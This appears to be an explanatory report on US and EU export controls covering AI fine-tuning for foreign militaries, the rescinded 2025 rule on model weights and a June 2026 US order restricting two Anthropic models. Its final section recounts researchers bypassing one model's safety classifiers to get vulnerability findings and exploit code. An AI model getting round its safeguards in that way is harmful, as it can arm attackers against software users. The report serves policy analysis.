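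Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025) reported that the department hoped to finish the rule by December 2025. Defense companies had told DDTC that the proposal was too broad and unclear, and would probably make slow licensing even slower. In June 2026 the regulations still contained the old three-part definition, so whether they cover the ministry's contract depends on what "military training" means.

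### Exemptions for close allies

DDTC must approve a defense service, often through a technical assistance agreement. CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service* reproduces an exception for training in the basic operation and maintenance of defense articles that the same customer has lawfully received from the United States. If the air force had bought an American targeting pod with the model inside, the company could teach its crews to run it, but retraining the model goes further than that. NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden get broader terms for maintenance, but training a model to find a launcher it used to miss would be hard to classify as maintenance because it improves the model.

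The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom is more useful. It is part of AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States, and the final version took effect on 30 December 2025 (State Department, 2025). It allows approved "authorized users" to transfer defense articles and services to one another without a licence, except for those on an Excluded Technology List. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), national government departments in both countries are authorized users under the final rule even if the official list does not name them. The Royal Air Force, as part of the Ministry of Defence, should therefore qualify.

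The company would still have to check the excluded list, which the final rule did not shorten, and tell the customer that American export law continues to apply. The exemption would not cover the French or Polish air force, even with an identical model, and the company would need DDTC's approval to fine-tune for either.

### A company tied to Chinese military intelligence

If the Shenzhen company's model were part of a weapon, the ITAR would apply, and the State Department has a policy of refusing defense services to China. A model that summarises documents is probably outside the ITAR. In that case the EAR apply through § 744.6 (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*), which covers only activities that no other department licenses or prohibits. Without a BIS licence, "U.S. persons" may not support certain work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,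 nor may they support military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added the restriction on military intelligence.

This support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the end user, even if it involves no product, American or otherwise. The EAR define U.S. persons to include American citizens wherever they live, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. The definition therefore covers a Canadian engineer working in California and an American working for a fine-tuning firm in Singapore.

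The Shenzhen company is not a military-intelligence end user. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the text of § 744.22, defines such a user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, and for China it names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. But the fine-tuning would benefit the Bureau through the company's reports, so engineers who know that the summaries go there need a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The kind of model hardly matters, since even the office assistant that needs no licence for an allied ministry would need one if the company supplied it to the Bureau.

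Section 744.22 applies once the American company sends any item subject to the EAR that it knows is for a military-intelligence end user, even if the item is on no control list. A set of training scripts or a labelled dataset would be enough. BIS also presumes denial of licence applications under this section.

Starting from a published open-weight model gives the company a weak argument. In 2024 BIS described it as "longstanding policy" that the limits on U.S. persons do not cover activities relating to published items. The regulation's written exclusion for published software applies only to separate prohibitions on support for chip-making and expressly does not affect the military-intelligence prohibition. The policy probably protects an American who answers a question about a published model. But a model fine-tuned on the Bureau's private reports is itself unpublished, so even a generous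 reading of the policy might not cover the engineers' work.

### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies these rules directly to AI. It lists three activities that may need a licence if someone knows that the resulting model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The first is exporting advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The second is transferring chips already abroad for the same purpose. The third, which matters most to a fine-tuning company, is a U.S. person's support for such training through "any contract, service, or employment".

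The statement defines training as using "large quantities of data" but gives no figure, so a fine-tune on a few hundred examples might fall outside the definition. Section 744.6 would still apply because it covers any service that benefits the Bureau.

The statement's opening condition about military-intelligence or weapons use limits the third activity it describes. Taken alone, the description of that activity mentions only training for a company headquartered in an embargoed country, which would cover a shopping assistant for a Beijing retailer. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* also reads the two together, and adds that the guidance can apply even if no item in the transaction is on the Commerce Control List.

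The remaining question is what a provider knows, and A&O Shearman notes that knowledge includes having reason to know. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argues that the guidance puts cloud providers on notice about their Chinese customers, which may let BIS treat them as knowing about a violation even if nobody told them. The firm thinks the resulting controls may be broader than those of the 2025 rule they replaced. The argument is plausible for a provider that ignores warning signs, but the guidance does not presume that every Chinese customer works for military intelligence.

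BIS issued separate advice on due diligence the same day. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the advice lists warning signs and suggests assurances to ask for, and a customer's unwillingness to answer may be a warning sign. Under the policy statement, BIS can also put a foreign company that trains such models on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign parties, even if the company has broken no American rule.

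### BIS's 2024 proposal on military support

The current limits on U.S. persons do not cover most of the Chinese armed forces. Suppose an ordinary army unit wants a model that sorts its personnel records. § 744.6 does not apply because the unit isn't an intelligence organisation, and the first limb of the ITAR does not apply because no weapon is involved. An American who fine-tuned the model on the unit's own servers might not need a licence, unless DDTC regarded the work as military training or advice.

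BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have closed most of this gap. In December 2022, Congress had widened the bureau's powers from foreign military intelligence to foreign military, security and intelligence services. The proposal would have restricted support for military end users and military production in all arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and for government intelligence agencies, both civilian and military, in 45 countries. A separate change would have extended the licence requirement for exports to military end users from specified items to everything subject to the EAR.

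BIS wrote its proposal to fit with the State Department's. DDTC would keep control of services connected with the Munitions List, and a company with DDTC's approval would not need a second licence from BIS for support that the approved service required. State would have exempted ordinary IT work from its control on intelligence assistance, but BIS listed such work among the services that need a licence if the customer is an intelligence agency in one of the 45 countries. Setting up an office assistant for such an agency would therefore have been exempt under State's rule but needed a licence from BIS. The BIS draft also excluded published items from its definition of support, which would have settled the doubt about open-weight models.

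As of mid-August 2026, BIS had not adopted the proposal, and § 744.6 still covered only military intelligence and the older weapons categories. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists the measure as still a proposed rule on a Commerce Department agenda, with target dates in 2025. In November 2026 BIS used § 744.24, which the draft had set aside for intelligence agencies, for its new rule on data centres.

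### Large-scale remote computing for Chinese-owned firms

Training a model also requires computing capacity. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing this capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop this circumvention and stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

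The rule leaves the rental itself outside the EAR and controls the chips. The licence requirement starts at more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", and a customer counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

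989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Whether a chip needs a licence may therefore depend on who rents it, even if it stays in the same building. Suppose a data centre in Japan bought its chips to serve a Japanese bank and later leases a thousand H100s to a Chinese-owned company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this change of use needs a separate licence, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Data centres that work together as a single network count as one. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content in foreign products does not apply, so building the chips into a Japanese server does not exempt them.

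BIS reviews these applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to military intelligence. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge.

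The rule applies regardless of the model's purpose. It covers a Chinese-owned games company that trains a large model in Japan, although neither § 744.6 nor the May 2025 guidance would apply to it. A small military job may fall outside the rule, because fine-tuning a mid-sized language model with a small add-on file can take just one server with eight H100s, about 1 per cent of the threshold. Only the limits on U.S. persons and on exports to military intelligence would stop an American company from doing that job for the Shenzhen firm.

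The rule could still affect a fine-tuning company with many Chinese-owned customers, because it counts indirect access. If the company rents servers in Japan for this work, the data centre probably has to add that capacity to its total, so its operator has a reason to ask who the customers are. The same work in a Virginia data centre appears to fall outside the rule, because chips that never leave the United States have not been exported.

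### The European Union's rules on technical assistance

The EU regulates this kind of help in its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, where "technical assistance" includes instruction, advice, training and consulting, whether in person or by electronic means. The EAR use the term similarly but treat technical assistance as a form of technology, while the EU controls it as a separate activity. The EU regulation covers people who provide assistance from the EU to another country, EU residents who provide it abroad, and EU residents who provide it to a foreign visitor inside the EU.

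The EU control is narrower than § 744.6 because it covers only assistance related to items on the EU's dual-use list. A provider needs authorisation if the national authority has informed it that the item may be intended for a prohibited use, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. The regulation exempts assistance to a group of close partners that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. It also exempts the transfer of public-domain information, which the ITAR definition of a defense service does not exclude.

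A European company fine-tuning the air force's targeting model would look mainly to national law, because the regulation does not govern assistance with military items. Fine-tuning the ministry's office assistant would need no authorisation, because an ordinary language model is not on the dual-use list.

The Shenzhen contract would probably escape the regulation for the same reason, unless the company's government had used its power to extend the rule to unlisted items. Even then, it is doubtful that military use in China would be covered, because the regulation recognises only arms embargoes formally imposed by the Council of the EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council, and the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989. A Dutch company might therefore be free to fine-tune the model, depending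 on Dutch law. An American engineer on its staff would still need a licence from BIS.

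## The 2025 US rule that put model weights on a control list

The controls on fine-tuning for foreign customers depend on who the customer is or what the model is for. In January 2025 the United States also tried to control the weights themselves, for any customer and any purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to the Commerce Control List.

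BIS issued the rule a week before President Biden left office and asked for public comments only afterwards, as the export-control statute allows. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply and until January 2026 to meet its main security conditions. Most of its 41 pages concern advanced chips. *The Parting Blow*, a client guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists the control on weights after a worldwide licence requirement for chips.

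### What the entry covered

The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of an AI model whose training took 10²⁶ or more "operations". Parameters are the values a model learns in training, which means its weights and some smaller adjustments called biases. The entry did not cover the architecture, the training data or the code that runs the model.

In the list's numbering, 4 stands for computers and E for technology. BIS described AI models as software programs in the rule's preamble, but it classified their weights as technology. For these models, this classification settled whether showing the weights to a foreign colleague was a deemed export.

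Operations are the arithmetic steps of training. The count included later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. BIS explained the method with a very simple network, a single layer that connects *I* inputs to *O* outputs and so has *N* = *I* × *O* weights. Passing one training example forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2*N* operations, and passing the error back takes another 4*N*. For *D* examples:

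operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

A rough version of this formula works for a language model if each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as one example. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

A developer could also work out in advance how long a training run would take to cross the line. Suppose a company has 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of the peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100:

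25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

With 100,000 such chips, the run would take 29 days. An exception in the rule's chip controls let most foreign buyers outside arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. At the same speed, a cluster of that many chips would need more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

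BIS included a rule on generated data to stop developers from keeping the count low by training a small model on text written by a large one. The rule applied if more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. The developer then had to add the operations that generated the data and, if the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train that model. For example, a company might have trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from an in-house model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The total would have been at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would have put the smaller model on the list. If several unpublished models had supplied the data, the company would have counted only the one trained with the most operations.

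### Open-weight models and the moving threshold

The entry excluded weights that the developer had published, in line with the general exemption in the EAR. However, a company that fine-tunes a published model creates new weights, which it may keep private. BIS therefore kept these new weights off the list unless the extra training took more than the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of a second figure, explained below.

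The preamble gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵. This is probably a slip, because the list entry, which is the binding text, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵, exactly a quarter of 10²⁶. Even when a company exceeded the allowance, the entry applied only if total training reached 10²⁶ operations. An open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then trained further with 3 × 10²⁵ would not have been covered.

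Few companies would have come near the allowance. By the formula above, fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/60,000 of the allowance. 4E091 would not have restricted a contractor that adapted an open-weight model to recognise tanks or summarise intercepts, although the ITAR or the end-use controls might have applied.

BIS also excluded some closed-weight models, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The preamble describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the entry itself compares training operations. Its threshold is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the most capable published model, as judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained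 with fewer operations than that was not on the list.

Suppose the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but efficient published methods could match it with 2 × 10²⁶. The rule would then exempt a closed model that took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, even if its developer's secret methods made it better than the open-weight model, and would control a closed model that took 2.5 × 10²⁶, even if it was worse.

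The second figure in the fine-tuning allowance is this same estimate, so the allowance would have grown with it. In the example, the allowance would be 25 per cent of 2 × 10²⁶, or 5 × 10²⁵ operations, twice its starting level. BIS specified that the estimate should not fall as training methods improved, so the threshold could rise but not fall. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exclusion probably exempted no models at first.

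The estimate is hard to make because it is for a training run that nobody has carried out. An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if those bodies had published any. Otherwise, the exporter could ask BIS for a classification.

### Licences and trusted countries

The rule required exporters to get a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world, including to close allies. BIS exempted many transfers through a new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the only one available for weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, gives the terms of the exception, which was open to companies from the United States and 18 other places. These were ten European Union members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands,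 Belgium, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

BIS chose these places because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and because their companies were likely to use advanced models in ways that served shared interests. The list did not include Poland, a NATO member, or Switzerland, Israel and India. Both a company and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a listed place, so a London firm with an Emirati parent did not qualify. A qualifying company could also keep the weights in most other countries, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

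The exception depended on how the company stored the weights, and the conditions were detailed:

- The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for commercial cloud services handling unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
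- The weights had to sit on devices that held no other organisation's data.
- The operator had to vet staff, and to exclude from unescorted access anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it in six months requires about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

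It is unclear whether these conditions applied inside the trusted countries, so a cautious exporter would have met them everywhere. The exception's wording applies them to every transfer of weights, including one to a data centre in Manchester. The separate guidelines for data centres pre-approved by BIS apply them only to storage outside the trusted countries.

For transfers outside the exception, BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the trusted countries. The preamble also includes a presumption of approval for the trusted destinations, but elsewhere in it BIS says it will presume denial for every application involving weights. The regulation does not include the presumption of approval.

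BIS also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies from the trusted countries, whatever the employees' nationality. An American laboratory could therefore have let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with covered weights without a licence. The waiver did not clearly cover visiting academics or summer interns, so the laboratory might have needed a licence to give them access.

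BIS stated that the rule placed no new limits on hosted access, meaning the applications and programming interfaces through which foreign users reach a model. The agency wanted foreign customers to keep using the models while the weights stayed in places it considered safe.

### Models made abroad and the warning to cloud providers

The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made product can be subject to the EAR if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. BIS extended this to weights by treating a data centre as a plant and its controlled chips and servers as "major components" of that plant. Weights came under the EAR if their training took 10²⁶ operations and used chips on the Commerce Control List.

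Under the rule, a French laboratory that trained a model near Paris with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on American-designed chips could have sent the weights to a Belgian company under the licence exception. To send them to a Brazilian bank, it would have needed a BIS licence, with a presumption of denial, even if its staff, data and code were all French. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not have removed this requirement, because the rule expressly covered weights that someone had trained further or compressed afterwards. The laboratory could have avoided American jurisdiction only by using other chips for the original training or by publishing the weights.

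Enforcing the rule against foreign companies would have been difficult. A weights file does not record how many operations were used in training, so BIS would have depended on the laboratory's records or on estimates from the size of its computing cluster.

The rule also left a domestic gap. A cloud provider in Virginia exports nothing when it rents computing power to an American customer and delivers the finished weights inside the United States. But if the customer is a subsidiary of a company in a country without trusted status, the parent may well want the weights. BIS responded by adding a "red flag" to its published list of warning signs that exporters should look into before going ahead with a transaction.

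BIS warned providers that rent out computing power about helping to train a covered model for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was outside the trusted countries. It saw a substantial risk of an unlicensed export, in which case the provider would have "aided and abetted" a violation. The provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS gave the example of a US subsidiary using a US provider, but the warning's wording covers any customer from outside the trusted countries.

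The warning did not forbid the rental or require the provider to monitor its customers' training runs, but it made it much harder for a provider to claim ignorance later. The rule was stricter with companies abroad that received large quantities of American chips under the trusted-country exception. They had to certify that, unless BIS agreed, they would not rent the chips to companies from outside the trusted countries for training covered models.

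### Three customers and a public release

Once all its provisions applied, the rule would have required the treatment below for a hypothetical American company with a single set of covered weights and customers in Britain, the United Arab Emirates and China.

The British firm, whose parent is also British, could receive the file without a licence if it met the storage conditions. It could also keep a copy in its own secured data centre in Abu Dhabi, but not in one in Shanghai.

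The Emirati firm would need a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The firm could still use the model through hosted access. An American cloud company could even keep the weights on its own secured servers in Abu Dhabi and sell the firm access from there, which would provide fast service without handing over the weights.

The Chinese firm would also need a licence and face the same presumption of denial, so the rule formally treated the United Arab Emirates and China alike for weights. But for chips, BIS would presume approval of exports to the Emirates up to a national quota and presume denial for China, with no quota. The exception also would not have let the American cloud company keep covered weights in China.

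If the company then posts the weights on a public website, they count as "published" and the entry no longer covers them, so all three customers can download them without anyone applying for a licence. The company can lawfully do this even though BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to a licence for selling the same file to one closely vetted firm in Abu Dhabi.

### Why BIS controlled weights

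BIS argued that advanced models could help people without specialist training build chemical or biological weapons, and could also support cyberattacks, improve military planning and make mass surveillance easier. It relied partly on assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security.

BIS argued for controlling weights because a model produces nothing useful without them, while architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered. Training new weights requires thousands of advanced chips, which the United States already controlled. If BIS blocked access to both the weights and the chips, a hostile government that knew exactly how a model worked would still be unable to run it.

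BIS also thought a leak would be permanent, because a terrorist group that obtained the file would keep the model's abilities and copies could spread at almost no cost. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. For these reasons, BIS wanted to control the file but not hosted access.

BIS meant the threshold to separate the next generation of models from those already in circulation. It accepted that controlling smaller models would achieve little, because companies around the world already held their weights and foreign developers offered similar models. It said it aimed to slow the spread of each new generation so that officials and developers had time to understand its risks. It also expected the added paperwork to be modest, estimating that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add about 800 filings.

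BIS decided that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks "for now", and it promised to watch for new risks. It pointed to small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation tools. It also judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power.

### Compute as a measure of danger

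BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that links performance to model size, the amount of training data and the operations used. It did not claim that 10²⁶ operations made a model dangerous. A compute threshold is also practical because developers set a budget of operations before training starts, so a company can know early whether it will need licences. Capability tests can be run only after a model exists, and companies and officials may disagree about which tests matter.

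BIS's evidence for the training-compute threshold holds only for a "fixed model architecture". Developers keep finding better architectures and training methods, and BIS noted that secret improvements let the makers of closed models get more ability from the same computing power. A company with better methods could therefore use fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train a model that is stronger than a rival's controlled model. The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, although many models do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer.

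A model's performance is also not a reliable measure of how dangerous it is. One of BIS's own examples was a model that learns from data on chemical compounds or biological sequences and then helps a non-expert make a weapon. Such a model might need far less computing power to train than a general chatbot, and if so, 4E091 would not have covered it. A missile seeker's vision model would also have fallen far below the threshold, though the ITAR already cover it. Conversely, the entry would have covered a video generator that took 10²⁶ operations to train, even if it contained no useful information about weapons.

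The threshold was a better measure of general ability than of any particular threat. That may be defensible in a rule for the most capable general models, since part of the worry is that nobody can list their uses in advance. The threshold is much less convincing as a defence against biological weapons, which would need to be based on what a model can do or what its developer trained it on. BIS acknowledged that "better measures of model capabilities may become available" and said it would consider them.

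### A threshold that anyone could raise

The rule used a moving threshold because of how it treated open-weight models. Once anyone can download a model, restricting exports of weaker ones adds little security, and a fixed threshold would have burdened American companies unnecessarily.

How much the United States controlled depended on which models had been published. The entry was tied to the most advanced published model in the world, wherever its developer was based. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match using efficient methods, every closed American model below that figure would have come off the list, including some that their developers considered too risky to publish. A rival government could have funded a strong release to loosen US controls, although it would also have been giving away its own best model.

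The flaw lies mainly in the test's use of operations to compare models. A strong open release could therefore free a closed model from control even if the closed model had unusual abilities that the open one lacked, such as skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Comparing abilities directly would have freed only closed models that added nothing to what was already available. A combined benchmark score would not necessarily show such a difference in abilities.

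### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding it. The same day, it issued its guidance on training AI models for military intelligence and weapons programmes. The official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) shows 67 public comments on the rule and a regulatory agenda entry whose title begins with "Rescinding".

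The announcement did not amend the regulations, however, and the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had disowned stayed in them for another 18 months. A lawyer advising a company that sent covered weights to Brazil in early 2026 could have cited the announcement as strong evidence that BIS would not object, but could not have cited an amendment.

The amendment came with the rule on remote access to chips, which BIS published on 19 November 2026. BIS says there that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", and says both there and on its website that the new changes formalise the rescission announced in May 2025. The statement about enforcement does not expressly release anyone from past liability, but it makes a prosecution for breaching 4E091 very unlikely.

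The November rule withdraws the worldwide licence requirement "and other regulatory changes" that the 2025 rule made. Those changes included ECCN 4E091, and the November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the Commerce Control List. On that wording, the entry is gone, along with the exception for trusted countries, the control on foreign-made weights and the warning to cloud providers. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored its earlier licence requirements for chips going to several groups of countries and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no new control on weights.

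### What covers weights now

Without the entry, the unpublished weights of an American general-purpose model are usually EAR99, so the exporter can send them to most countries without a licence. Weights made for a controlled product can still fall under that product's software or technology entry.

Controls based on the recipient or the purpose still apply to EAR99 weights. These include controls on military intelligence, weapons of mass destruction and companies on the Entity List. US embargoes also restrict exports to a few countries, such as North Korea. BIS can require a licence for a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June 2026.

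Under these rules, the American company in the example could send its weights to the British, Emirati and Chinese firms without a licence, provided that no such letter or restriction applied. It would not have to check the data centre's windows or guards. The French laboratory could ordinarily sell its model to the Brazilian bank without US approval, even if it had trained the model on American chips.

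## The June 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months after BIS announced that it would drop its control on model weights, the Commerce Department required licences by letter for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models from the San Francisco company Anthropic that had been on the market for three days. The order lasted 18 days. Its legality depended on whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it on the company's own servers, which American export law has still not settled.

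### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5, the public version, has extensive safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with possible cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

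At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could have either model. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions covered: sending the model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

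The ban on releases inside the United States covered Anthropic's own staff. The ordinary deemed-export rule often treats a Canadian engineer more leniently than a Chinese one, but this order applied to nationals of every foreign country. Permanent residents were still exempt, so the order restricted an Indian engineer on a work visa but not an Indian colleague with a green card.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a suit against the order. In principle, Anthropic could have blocked only foreigners, but a provider typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and internet connection, none of which establishes citizenship or immigration status. Business customers make the problem worse, because a company that builds a model into its own product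 has users the model's developer never deals with.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

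### Two accounts of the risk

Lutnick wrote, without giving details, that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Officials and former officials gave the government's fuller explanation, which concerned a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, showed the government the bypass. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

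Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, does such assessments.

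Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, disputed the seriousness of the bypass. The company called the bypass narrow and said the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said the flaws exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a method that opened up a wide range of cyber abilities. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

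Anthropic later gave a more specific account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit.

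Anthropic made this comparison itself, but it is a good answer to the claim that the reported bypass gave foreign intelligence services something new, since they could have got equivalent help from models the US government had not restricted. It is a weaker answer to the concern that someone could find a broader bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a general way to defeat such safeguards. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what one narrow bypass implies about future ones.

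Some observers doubted that the risk was the only reason for the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the order.

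### The partial clearance and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, relaxing the order for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Quartz (2026) reports that the list had roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

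Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This fits the way export licensing works, though it looks odd if the danger was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. An official can assess a list of 100 named organisations, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public. The exemption for foreign employees also meant that the listed organisations didn't have to separate their staff by nationality.

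Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Spencer Fane, the withdrawal letter records Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

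Anthropic announced that it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these now go to an older model. The company reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". It also promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

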